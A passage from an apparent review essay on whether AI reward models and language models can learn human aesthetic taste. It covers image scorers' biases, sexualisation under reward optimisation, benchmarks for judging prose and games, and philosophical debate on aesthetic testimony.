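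PickScore, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS) use both the image and the user's prompt. All three learn from people's choices or rankings, using versions of the Bradley–Terry formula, but those people had different tasks.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a free web app in which people typed a prompt, received two images and chose the one they preferred or declared a tie. The researchers trained PickScore on 583,747 of these examples, from 4,375 users. It starts from CLIP, which converts both the prompt and the image into lists of numbers, and calculates

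score = T × (t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + …)

where the t's describe the prompt, the v's describe the image and T sets the scale. Training adjusts CLIP so that the chosen image gets the higher score.

For *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues recruited annotators through a data company. The annotators rated each image on its match to the prompt, realism and harmlessness, then ranked four to nine images per prompt. The researchers list sexual content among the problems they wanted to reduce. They built the model on BLIP, another network that connects images with text.

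For *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), Wu, Hao and colleagues hired 57 contractors, 32 women and 25 men, with no special training in art. The researchers also had ChatGPT rewrite most of the prompts to remove style words and contradictions, which greatly reduced the number of sexual or otherwise unsafe prompts.

| Scorer | What it receives | Who judged the images | How they judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
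| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | Image | Photography site members and AI enthusiasts | Scores from 1 to 10 |
| PickScore | Image and prompt | People who had written the prompts | Choice between two images |
| ImageReward | Image and prompt | Annotators from a data company | Ratings, then a ranking |
| HPS v2 | Image and prompt | 57 contractors | A ranking |

PickScore predicted app users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, counting ties as partly right. Friends and colleagues of the researchers, who hadn't written the prompts, scored 68.0%. The LAION predictor scored 56.8%, no better than guessing. It doesn't measure whether an image shows what someone asked for, and two images from the same prompt may differ little in overall quality. A model can therefore learn to predict people's ratings of photographs and still do no better than chance at predicting which of two generated images they will choose.

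Newer reward models may reflect the tastes of a more carefully selected group of people. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that annotators first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair in the main dataset, and the researchers used only pairs on which confidence in the preferred image exceeded 95%. This makes the data more reliable, but it removes many of the cases in which tastes differ. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead fits a separate reward to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users.

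### Which images pass the threshold

Taylor and colleagues examined what happens when developers keep only images to which the LAION predictor gives at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. About 625,000 of 1.2 billion images pass. The researchers compared how often words about identity appeared in the captions of these images with how often they appeared overall, using a measure of this form:

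association = log (share of passing captions with the word / share of all captions with the word)

If "woman" appeared in 2% of all captions, a 3% share of passing captions would make the association positive, and a 1% share would make it negative.

Words for women had the strongest positive association of all the identity terms tested, while words for men and for LGBTQ+ people had negative ones. Among the passing images, 15,706 had captions that mentioned women, more than for any other group, but these were only about 2.5% of the total. The word "gay" appeared in 102 captions and "lesbian" in 20.

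The predictor also scored 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. The table gives results for six types of picture.

| Type of picture | Median score | Number scoring 6.5 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 5.97 | 539 of 4,602 | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 5.90 | 693 of 14,112 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 5.87 | 505 of 13,358 | 3.8% |
| Nude painting | 5.45 | 3 of 1,923 | 0.2% |
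| Illustration | 5.36 | 11 of 1,902 | 0.6% |
| Abstract painting | 4.94 | 0 of 4,968 | 0% |

One of 762 works by Pablo Picasso passed, compared with 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, who painted realistic street scenes. Only 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art passed. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the African, Egyptian or Islamic collections. Many works in those collections are objects rather than flat pictures, which probably explains some of the difference, since only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative art passed.

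Taylor and colleagues connect the result for women with the male gaze. The critic John Berger used this idea to argue that Western artists depicted women to flatter an imagined male viewer. They add that one man built the predictor largely according to his own taste. The results for nude paintings weaken this explanation. If the predictor had mainly learned what heterosexual men desire, nudes should have passed often, but they passed only about one-thirtieth as often as portraits.

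This doesn't rule out a male gaze, which can also affect how artists portray clothed women. Many of the nudes may also be in modern styles that score low whatever they depict. But sexual desire is a poor explanation for the ranking as a whole. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is closer to a measure of photorealism. That explanation better fits the scores for abstract art and street scenes.

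The source of the pictures might help explain why captions mentioning women do better than captions mentioning men, which photorealism alone wouldn't explain. Images above the threshold came disproportionately from sites where photographers and artists share or sell their work, such as 500px and DeviantArt. If photographers on these sites take more portraits of women, pictures of women would pass more often even if the predictor gave equally good portraits of men the same scores.

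### Altering a single photograph

A more controlled test is to change one feature of a picture and see how the score changes. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, did this with photographs of 210 real faces, lightening or darkening only the skin in small steps. The LAION predictor and PickScore tended to score the original higher than both the lighter and darker versions.

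Lightening and darkening the skin both lowered the scores, which is hard to explain as a preference for light or dark skin. To test whether skin mattered at all, Xu changed the lightness of everything else by the same amount. The scores fell about as much as before, within measurement uncertainty. These two scorers apparently penalise changes to the original photograph, which Xu calls a fidelity preference.

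This explanation doesn't fit all four scorers that Xu tested. When Xu also shifted the colours of whole photographs and blurred them, only the LAION predictor gave clearly lower scores for every kind of change. PickScore did so for three of the four but gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores. ImageReward clearly penalised only blur, and HPS v2 penalised none of the changes. Xu calls HPS v2's response to skin lightness negligible, partly because its scores changed about 90 times less than the LAION predictor's. That comparison means little because the two scorers use different scales and HPS v2's scores vary within a very narrow range.

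Xu also found that AI-generated faces can give misleading results. The LAION predictor appeared to favour darker skin quite strongly on 54 generated faces, but showed a slight tendency to favour lighter skin on real photographs. Image generators may change the lighting and other details along with skin tone, and a scorer may respond to those differences instead.

Body shape would be more relevant to sexual attraction, but Xu couldn't measure its effect properly. Widening or narrowing a person's torso also distorted the image, and the scores changed with the amount of distortion, not the width of the body. So it remains unknown whether these scorers favour the body shapes people find attractive.

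Taylor and colleagues show which existing pictures pass a threshold, but the pictures differ in many ways at once, so the results don't identify the cause. Xu's method can identify the effect of a single change, but it provides little information about which pictures pass, and Xu didn't test whether changing a man into a woman would raise a score. A scorer could penalise alterations to any photograph and still give higher scores to photographs of women. People may also prefer natural-looking photographs to altered ones, so a scorer that favours unaltered photographs isn't necessarily wrong about human taste.

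### Optimising images for a high score

Scores can have larger effects when developers use them to change images. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied this with generators that turn a prompt and a set of random numbers, called noise, into a picture. Different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. The researchers left the generator unchanged and searched for the noise that would give the highest score:

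best noise = the ε that maximises R(G(ε, p), p)

Here ε is the noise, p is the prompt, G is the generator and R is the scorer. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly makes a small adjustment:

new ε = ε + η × gradient of [K(ε) + λR(G(ε, p), p)]

The gradient is the direction in which the quantity in brackets rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. K discourages unusual noise, and λ sets how much the score counts. The researchers ran 100 steps for each image.

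The prompts were ordinary, such as a full-body photo of a woman holding a book or a man riding a bike. A separate program flagged images with sexual or otherwise unsafe content. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The proportion of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Some subjects wore fewer clothes or took up sexualised poses not specified in the prompts.

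The researchers acknowledge that the program that detected sexual content might classify women's bodies as sexual more readily than men's. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the skin measurements don't depend on what the program classifies as sexual.

The researchers used a score called Incompression, calculated from the amount of fine detail in a picture, as a control. It wasn't trained on human preferences, so it helps show how the search changes images without a learned taste. The main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether the search raised or lowered the amount of detail. Either way, the control can't separate the effects of different people's preferences. Comparing PickScore with the other reward models is more informative for that.

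PickScore increased sexual content and visible skin more than any other score tested. ImageReward and the LAION predictor also affected women more than men with one of the three generators. The scores have different scales, and the researchers used a different preset weight, λ, for each. They may therefore have optimized more strongly for PickScore than for the other scores, which would exaggerate its effect relative to theirs.

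Optimising for other scores changed the race or sex of the person in the picture. In a second experiment, the researchers started with noise that produced a person of a particular race and sex, but used prompts that mentioned only an occupation. Optimising for HPS turned 89% of the non-white people into people the classifier labelled white. Optimising for ImageReward did the same to 76%, and also turned more than 39% of the women into men. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every image reward model has mainly learned heterosexual men's desire for women.

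### Why the images became sexualised

The generator is probably part of the cause. Generators learn from pictures on the web, many of which sexualise women, so a small change in the noise may easily lead to such a picture. The largest increase, 25 percentage points, came from PickScore with the generator PixArt-α. But the generator alone can't explain why PickScore had a larger effect than other scores with the same three generators.

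A second possible cause is the set of images that PickScore's raters saw. Kirstain and colleagues filtered out prompts with sexual terms and banned people who generated sexual images, but they acknowledge that some sexual images remained. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. People who asked for sexual images would choose the ones that fulfilled the request. PickScore could then have learned to score images with bare skin higher, even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

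A third possible explanation is the users' own desire. They were choosing images for themselves, and some may have preferred a revealing picture of a woman even when their prompt was innocent. Desire had less chance to influence ImageReward, whose annotators had to consider harmlessness, or HPS v2, whose contractors worked with cleaner prompts. The smaller effects of ImageReward and HPS are consistent with this explanation, but their raters may also have seen fewer sexual images. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by finding pairs in Pick-a-Pic with innocent prompts in which one image shows more skin. If users chose that image more often, even when the pictures were equally good in other respects, desire would be the better explanation.

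Even then, the data wouldn't show whether users chose the image because they found it beautiful, arousing or funny.

The fourth possibility is over-optimisation, in which the search raises a score so far that it no longer tracks people's preferences. Suppose a picture's score is people's opinion of it plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A picture that scores 4 points above average will then typically be only 2 points above average in people's opinion. Choosing high-scoring pictures still helps, but half of the apparent improvement is error.

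Kirstain and colleagues found that modest selection does help. When they generated many images for each prompt and picked the one with the highest PickScore, people preferred it to an ordinary image from the same generator 71% of the time. A step-by-step search can go much further and reach images unlike any that people rated, where the reward model's errors may be much larger. In an extreme example, the predicted scores of the fear-optimised images in *SpiderNets* passed the top of the scale.

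Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't ask people whether they preferred the sexualised images to the originals, so we can't tell whether the sexualisation was over-optimisation. If users of the Pick-a-Pic app would choose the sexualised images, PickScore has learned their preference correctly, and the problem is that developers apply it to everyone. If they would reject them, the search has exploited an error in PickScore. People might also like the early changes in the search but not the later ones. Showing them images from several points in the search would test this.

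### Exaggerated stimuli and peak shift

Animals also respond strongly to things they would never meet in nature. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In 1950, the biologists Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli.

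Something similar can result from learning. In 1959, H. M. Hanson reported an experiment in which pigeons got food for pecking a key lit with greenish light of one wavelength, but not when the wavelength was slightly longer. When he later tested other colours, the pigeons pecked most at a wavelength shorter than the one that had earned them food. Psychologists call this peak shift. One explanation is that the pigeons learned both to approach the first colour and to avoid the second. Their tendency to peck, minus their tendency to avoid, would then be greatest at a wavelength slightly shorter than the rewarded one.

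The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein proposed in 1999 that much art works this way. They argued that artists find what distinguishes a subject and exaggerate it, as a caricaturist does with a politician's nose. They also cited Indian sculptures of goddesses, whose narrow waists and full hips and breasts exaggerate the differences between female and male bodies. If they are right, people can find an exaggerated body more beautiful than any real one, and sexual desire may contribute to this.

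Reward models learn from similar contrasts, since each training example pairs a picture someone chose with one they rejected. If people usually choose the more colourful of two pictures, a simple scorer may learn that more colour is always better, although people would dislike a picture with far too much. A linear formula such as the LAION predictor's is especially prone to this, because its score can't peak at a middle value of any of CLIP's numbers.

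But the comparison fails because the gull chick itself pecks more at the rod, whereas an optimised image only gets a high score from the reward model, which is evidence of what people like only if they like the image too. The chick's response also depends on its drive to feed, while a reward model has no drive and gives the same picture the same score every time.

The images that Abdel Magid and colleagues describe don't fit peak shift very well either. Exaggeration keeps the subject the same, as when a sculptor enlarges a goddess's hips. But when a picture of a woman holding a book becomes a nude, its subject has changed, which looks more like a switch to another kind of picture that the scorer had learned to rate highly. Peak shift may better explain smaller changes, such as smoother skin or brighter colours, though the study didn't measure those.

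### When people ask for an ugly picture

People sometimes want a picture that most others would find ugly or disturbing. War art may need to be horrible, and a photographer may blur a picture on purpose. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognise when a user has asked for such a picture.

The researchers had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or broken objects. Several image generators then made one picture from each original caption and another from its rewrite. Each reward model received the rewritten caption and both pictures, and had to give the better match a higher score. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, which agreed well with people's judgements. The table includes CLIP and BLIP, which weren't trained on preferences.

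| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS, another reward model | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Only HPSv3 did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. But all six reward models did worse than CLIP and BLIP, and developers had built several of the six from networks of this kind. So the prompts can't have been too difficult for such networks to process. Training on preferences seems to have made the reward models give more weight to conventional beauty and less to the request.

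HPSv3 was also poor at recognising requests for fear and other unpleasant emotions. The researchers edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, frightened or sad, while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described the unpleasant emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases. People can find a tornado beautiful without finding it pleasant, and a system that treats a frightened face as a flaw even when the prompt asks for one would be a poor guide to that kind of beauty.

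Generators can acquire the same bias from the reward models used to train them. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux trained to score highly on HPS v2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, when DanceFlux was asked for an unattractive picture, the result matched that request no better than the picture it made from the ordinary caption. When Guo and colleagues asked for faces with particular expressions, DanceFlux usually got happy faces right but failed on most of the angry, frightened and sad ones. An earlier version of Flux followed requests for unpleasant emotions better.

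The bias also affects pictures that people made. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur, grain or extreme exposure, and had an image generator make a clean picture of the same subject for each. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15, even though the prompt asked for the effect. Some of this difference may come from a general preference for the polished look of AI images, since only the clean pictures were AI-generated. HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* only 5.23, while attractive AI-generated images often score between 10 and 15.

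These reward models receive the prompt as well as the image, and their developers use them to train generators that people expect to follow instructions. Someone who asks for a frightening face and gets a smiling one hasn't received what she asked for, even if the smiling face is more attractive. That would be true even if reward models are supposed to find attractive pictures and most users want them, as a developer could reply. Guo and colleagues accept that the models do what their developers intended.

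The way developers collect preferences may explain some of the differences between the models. PickScore and the first version of HPS did best among the reward models, and both learned from people choosing among generated images online. ImageReward, HPS v2.1 and HPSv3 learned mostly or entirely from recruited annotators judging images for prompts they hadn't written. An annotator who sees a request for a bleak, blurry street may still choose the prettier picture, whereas the person who wrote the request would probably choose the bleak one. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differ in their prompts, images and training. But the difference in raters may help explain why PickScore was the best of the six at recognising requests for ugliness and also produced the most sexualised images. Its raters were choosing pictures for themselves, so their choices could reflect both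 unusual artistic aims and sexual desire.

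## Judging prose and games

If the lack of bodily drives were the main obstacle to learning human taste, AI systems should do better where taste depends less on the body. Prose and simple computer games are useful comparisons because a language model can read every word of a story and write every line of a game's code, even though it can't smell a molecule or feel hungry.

### Choosing the better of two texts

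*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether models can recognise the better written of two texts when neither contains obvious mistakes. Twenty language models wrote the texts, in English and Chinese, covering 51 kinds of writing from romance to product manuals. A filter removed those with serious errors. Trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were similar. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. The lengths were only roughly matched, since the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

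Four standard reward models, which output a score directly, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Fourteen general language models, asked to choose between the two texts, averaged 53.9%. The researchers also tested three reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
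| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |

Ying and colleagues conclude from the 81.8% that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning, but that is one model's score in one language. In English, the other two reasoning models did no better than RM-Mistral. The standard models are also an odd group, since they include AceMath, which Nvidia built to judge mathematics. AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have identical English scores in seven of eight genres. This looks like a copying error, though leaving out one of the two rows would raise the standard models' average only to about 53.5%.

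Other research on whether reasoning helps is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that judges trained on readers' votes predicted preferences between stories more accurately if they reasoned first. In *RMGAP* (2026), reward models that generate a written judgement did worse on writing than on reasoning tasks, while those that score directly still did well on writing. The written reasons also may not determine the verdict. A model in *What is Good?* (2026) praised the vocabulary of literary texts, but its scores didn't change when the researchers simplified that vocabulary.

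WritingPreferenceBench also allows a rough test of whether lacking bodily drives makes models worse judges of writing, because functional documents such as meeting minutes should appeal to the body less than fiction does. In English, the 14 general models did judge functional documents better, averaging 62% against 53% for fiction. In Chinese, they judged fiction better, averaging 66% against 46% for functional documents. A lack of hunger or desire can't easily explain a difference that changes direction with the language. The English and Chinese sets also had different texts and annotators, whose standards may have differed.

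The smaller genres have too few pairs for us to learn much from their scores. Most models' scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of about 9%, which implies that the genre has only 11 pairs. A model could therefore gain 27 percentage points by getting three more right.

### Newer judges

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 263 of these pairs as part of LongJudgeBench, a larger benchmark. The models averaged 57.8%. GPT-5.2 scored 53% with a simple prompt and 57% with written criteria, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 64% when it reasoned first. Several of these models now have stronger successors, which may do better.

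Some models had difficulty partly because their choices depended on which text came first. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first text would score 50%. GPT-5.2 changed its choice when the order changed on 46% of pairs. To reach 53% overall, it must have been right on about 55% of the others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice on 62% of pairs, but must have been right on about 72% of the rest. DeepSeek's sensitivity to order therefore hides some knowledge of people's preferences, while GPT-5.2's hides little.

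The models had trouble with more than matters of taste. With the simplest prompt, they averaged 58% accuracy on creative writing, 55% on deciding whether the answer to a long piece of reasoning was correct, and 52% on comparing the insight of medical reviews. When Chen and colleagues supplied reference answers, accuracy on the reasoning task rose to 82%. They couldn't do the same for creative writing because they had no suitable references.

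*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared people's ratings of 100 human and 100 AI stories with those of one open-source language model. People rated the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The model gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. For the human stories, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's (Kendall's tau) was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These figures may partly reflect how the model used the scale, because a model that gives nearly every story full marks can't rank them well. Language models can do better on some literary qualities. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a model's novelty ratings tracked the preferences of both expert writers and ordinary users.

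### Learning from readers' votes

Most of the models above had no training on the readers whose taste they had to predict. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, trained a small language model on votes for stories in a Reddit forum. Its AUC, the chance that it would score a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen less popular one, was about 0.79. When the researchers removed the influence of clues unrelated to quality, the AUC fell towards 0.73, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

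They also built a model that used only criteria that can be put into words or checked by a program, such as whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud. It reached about 0.67. Since guessing gives 0.5, they calculate the share of the learned preference that the criteria capture as

share captured = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For the story votes, this is 0.165/0.29, or 57%, and somewhat more after removing the unrelated clues. The remainder is what the model learned from the votes but nobody had managed to state as a rule.

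If this remainder came mainly from bodily feeling, it should be small in fields where the body matters little. Spangher and colleagues found a remainder in every field they studied. It was largest in creative writing and academic peer review, at 34% to 39%, but on some tasks it reached 26% in mathematics and 28% in programming. It was only about 15% for votes on jokes, although laughter is a bodily response. Evidently, appetite and fear are not the only reasons some preferences are hard to put into words. The researchers suggest that novelty and surprise partly explain this, and that large groups develop unwritten shared standards.

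Readers also disagree about prose, so a model may learn one group's taste and fail with another. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and other college-educated readers. When they judged the style of passages by human experts and by GPT-4o, the trained writers had an estimated 32% chance of preferring GPT-4o's, and the others had a 53% chance. After the researchers trained models further on particular authors' books, both groups preferred the AI passages. Most disagreement of this kind has no obvious connection with bodily drives, since both groups presumably have similar ones.

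### Ranking everything from gravity to sex

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and reward models rank a broader range of things, including the body. The human rankings come from EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two things, people or ideas from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The paper uses 1.8 million of these choices, made by 12,515 users and covering about 7,500 items. Ten reward models scored each item as an answer to the question of what single thing, person or concept is the greatest ever.

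The models' rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.29 with the human ranking. Ignoring ties, this means a model and the human ranking put about 64% of pairs, or (1 + 0.29)/2, in the same order. The models agreed with one another on about 78% of pairs. The table lists some items that the models ranked lower than people did. The first three were only about 300 places lower, but several of the others were thousands of places lower.

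| Item | Human rank | Average rank among models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Black people | 202.55 | 6,591 |

The models ranked sex low, as one would expect of systems without sexual desire. Christian and colleagues suggest that learning what people value from language alone may leave such blind spots. But the models also ranked computers and electronics far lower than people did, and no bodily drive explains why people value those. Breathing, which the body needs more urgently than sex, stayed in the models' top 5%.

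Training against harmful answers better explains the low rank of the items about sex. The rejected answers in such training data often include sexual material, so a reward model may learn to mark down any mention of it. The low rank of "Black people", which a missing bodily drive would not explain, fits this account because names of minority groups also appear disproportionately in rejected answers. Researchers could test this by training two reward models on the same data, but leaving the examples about harm out of one. If sex ranked higher in that model, the examples about harm would be lowering its rank.

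The two rankings are also based on different questions. A person may rank sex above bicycles but find it a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The volunteers saw pictures and were not a representative sample. Some of the models' choices look like noise, such as putting "Sports bra" first.

### Games that people pay to play

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested whether AI can make, rather than judge, things people like. In their first experiment, 296 people each designed three computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one resembling Tetris, and had three rounds to improve it. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote one short description of an improved game and sent it to the same coding agent, but couldn't test or revise the result. The experiment therefore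 compared human and AI direction of the same coding agent.

Participants then tried other people's games and stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play each one for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A computer drew a random price, and they bought the game at that price if it was below their stated maximum. They had good reason to state their true maximum, because overstating or understating it could only hurt them. On average, they were willing to pay $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones.

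The researchers then recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, and 549 new buyers. The professionals' games also sold for 0.16 standard deviations less than the AI's. Buyers rated the AI's games more fun, more creative and more polished than either human group's games. *Production with and by AI* (Conlon, 2026) reports three experiments, the first registered in advance and the other two added as the project went on.

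Buyers who didn't know who had designed a game guessed no better than chance, and telling others had no clear effect on what they would pay, so buyers weren't simply favouring AI. Amateur designers had predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more, but both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea.

The human designers had bodies, drives and, in the first experiment, the same average tastes as their customers, because the same people did both jobs. None of this gave them an advantage over the AI. But the result doesn't show that the AI knew what people would enjoy. Its instructions averaged 235 words, compared with 60 for amateurs and 89 for professionals, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest it may have won by putting more ideas into each game. If a model could predict which of two AI-designed games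 would sell for more, that would be clearer evidence of taste.

These games were also made in a single session and played for about a minute. A designer with months to watch players get bored or excited might make better use of her own reactions.

### Why prose and games are hard to compare with faces

Taken at face value, the results suggest that models judge faces better than prose. If missing drives were the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite. The best models' rank correlation with people's ratings of faces was about 0.75. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, those models would put about 78% of randomly chosen pairs of faces in the same order as the average person, compared with 58% for newer models on prose.

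But the face photographs varied widely in attractiveness, whereas the texts in each writing pair answered the same prompt and had passed a filter for errors. The models would do worse if tested only on faces of similar attractiveness. Averages over many people are also more stable than three annotators' judgments. Ying and colleagues compare the models with guessing, not with new readers. If new readers differed in their judgments as much as those in the study of AI passages, they would probably disagree with many of the annotators' choices, so a score of 58% might be closer to human performance than it appears.

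The game experiments measure willingness to pay, which is different from a rating. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a story labelled as human or AI writing. The AI label lowered their assessments of the story, but not the time they spent reading it or the amount they would pay to finish it. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they would have overestimated the label's effect.

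Judgments of prose also depend partly on the body. The annotators' instructions for WritingPreferenceBench covered emotional resonance, and the texts included love stories and suspense. A reader may prefer a ghost story because it makes her skin prickle, and a player may prefer a game because it makes her heart race. Proofs and product manuals would be better comparisons with faces, but researchers would need to have people and models judge them by the same method, using pairs on which people agree as often as they do on pairs of faces.

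## From predicting taste to acting on it

A system that orders someone's dinner or chooses the pictures she sees can predict her choices correctly and still serve her badly, because people sometimes choose things out of habit or against their own interests.

### Values the body carries

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2022 that AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act on human values, neglects the values that people's bodies carry. Researchers usually infer values from what people say and choose, but the body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and much else within healthy ranges mostly without the person noticing. Miller compares these mechanisms to a thermostat, which has a goal in the sense that it keeps a room warm, though it feels nothing. A system can't learn such goals by asking people, so it would need to learn biology and perhaps use medical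 sensors.

In one of Miller's examples, a woman training for a jiu-jitsu competition tells a sparring robot to attack as hard as it can. She doesn't mean it literally, and she probably can't say how much force would break her elbow, so the robot has to know already. In another, a teenager with anorexia says she shouldn't eat today, while her heart rhythm and blood chemistry suggest that she may soon die if she doesn't. Miller doesn't think the body's needs should always override what a person wants. A person with a painful terminal illness may want to die although her body is still working to stay alive, and a firefighter may risk his life for a stranger.

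Ryan Dobson, replying to the essay online, argued that the body's values matter only because the body affects a person's experience. On this view, an AI system should protect someone's liver for her sake, not the liver's. Dobson also doubted that the sparring robot needs a complete understanding of anatomy, since it could be careful or refuse to fight.

Contraception supports Dobson's first point. Reproduction is one of the main functions the body evolved to perform, but a woman on the pill wouldn't want an assistant to encourage her to conceive. Miller insists that such functions are real and not just something people read into nature. He may be right, but a function can be real without anyone having a reason to promote it. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) discuss the related worry that the evolutionary origins of people's values may give us reason to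 distrust those values.

Many of Miller's examples, such as the body's defences against cancer, have little to do with taste because nobody feels them. People feel hunger and desire, but they also write about both. His argument applies better to motives that people feel but don't report, for example when someone picks the more revealing of two pictures and records only the choice.

In *The heterogeneity of human value types*, Miller considers whether an algorithm could learn everything about human values from an enormous record of books, videos, purchases and searches. He suspects that a superintelligent system could do so in principle, but asks how anyone would check that it had. A value-learning researcher replied that checking is just as hard when programmers design the categories of value by hand. Miller said he wasn't proposing hand-designed categories. He wants developers to test each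 type of value separately, because a system that has learned people's taste in films may not have learned their religious or sexual values. The vision-language models described earlier, for example, predicted average ratings of photographs well but got the effect of age on the appeal of erotic pictures backwards.

### Judging beauty without experiencing it

Some philosophers would deny that a system without experiences can judge beauty, however well it predicts people's taste. Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle (1980), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), holds that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that, with few exceptions, one person can't pass them on to another. On this view, if a friend tells you that a painting is beautiful, you learn what your friend thinks, but you can't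 yet judge the painting yourself.

An aesthetic scorer receives the picture itself, which is more than you get from a friend who tells you about it. But Wollheim's Acquaintance Principle requires an experience of the picture, and there is no reason to think a weighted sum of numbers has one. Even a vivid description may not be enough for a human judge. *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery* considers someone who imagines a painting from someone else's description, and suggests calling this a "second-hand experience", which still doesn't satisfy the principle.

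Philosophers who distrust aesthetic testimony disagree about what is wrong with it. Some think it can't provide knowledge. Robert Hopkins thinks it can, but he argues that some further rule makes it wrong to base a belief on it. C. Thi Nguyen argues that people value the process of judging a work more than reaching the right judgment. He compares relying on someone else's verdict to taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon. *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* (2024) argues that understanding why something is beautiful depends on fine-grained concepts that some kinds of testimony can't teach.

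The principle also has apparent counterexamples. A conceptual artwork may consist mainly of an idea, so someone might be able to judge it from a description alone, though Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* argues that such works don't refute the principle. People also seem willing to take others' word that a lost work was beautiful.

In a 2022 book, Jon Robson argues that we should accept aesthetic testimony unless someone gives us a good reason not to, because we rely on testimony about almost everything else. One difficulty for him is that it sounds wrong to call a film gripping if you haven't seen it. Robson thinks a speaker who does this is advertising her own ability to appreciate films, so listeners expect her to have used it, though her belief that the film is gripping may still be reasonable.

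*Aesthetic Testimony*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that the remark is poor evidence of this ability, since the speaker may just be spouting opinions. It also criticises Robson's claim that beliefs about beauty can't be held to any standard beyond those for belief in general. A subset can have requirements that the whole set doesn't, and the review finds nothing in the book to show why beliefs about beauty couldn't have their own.

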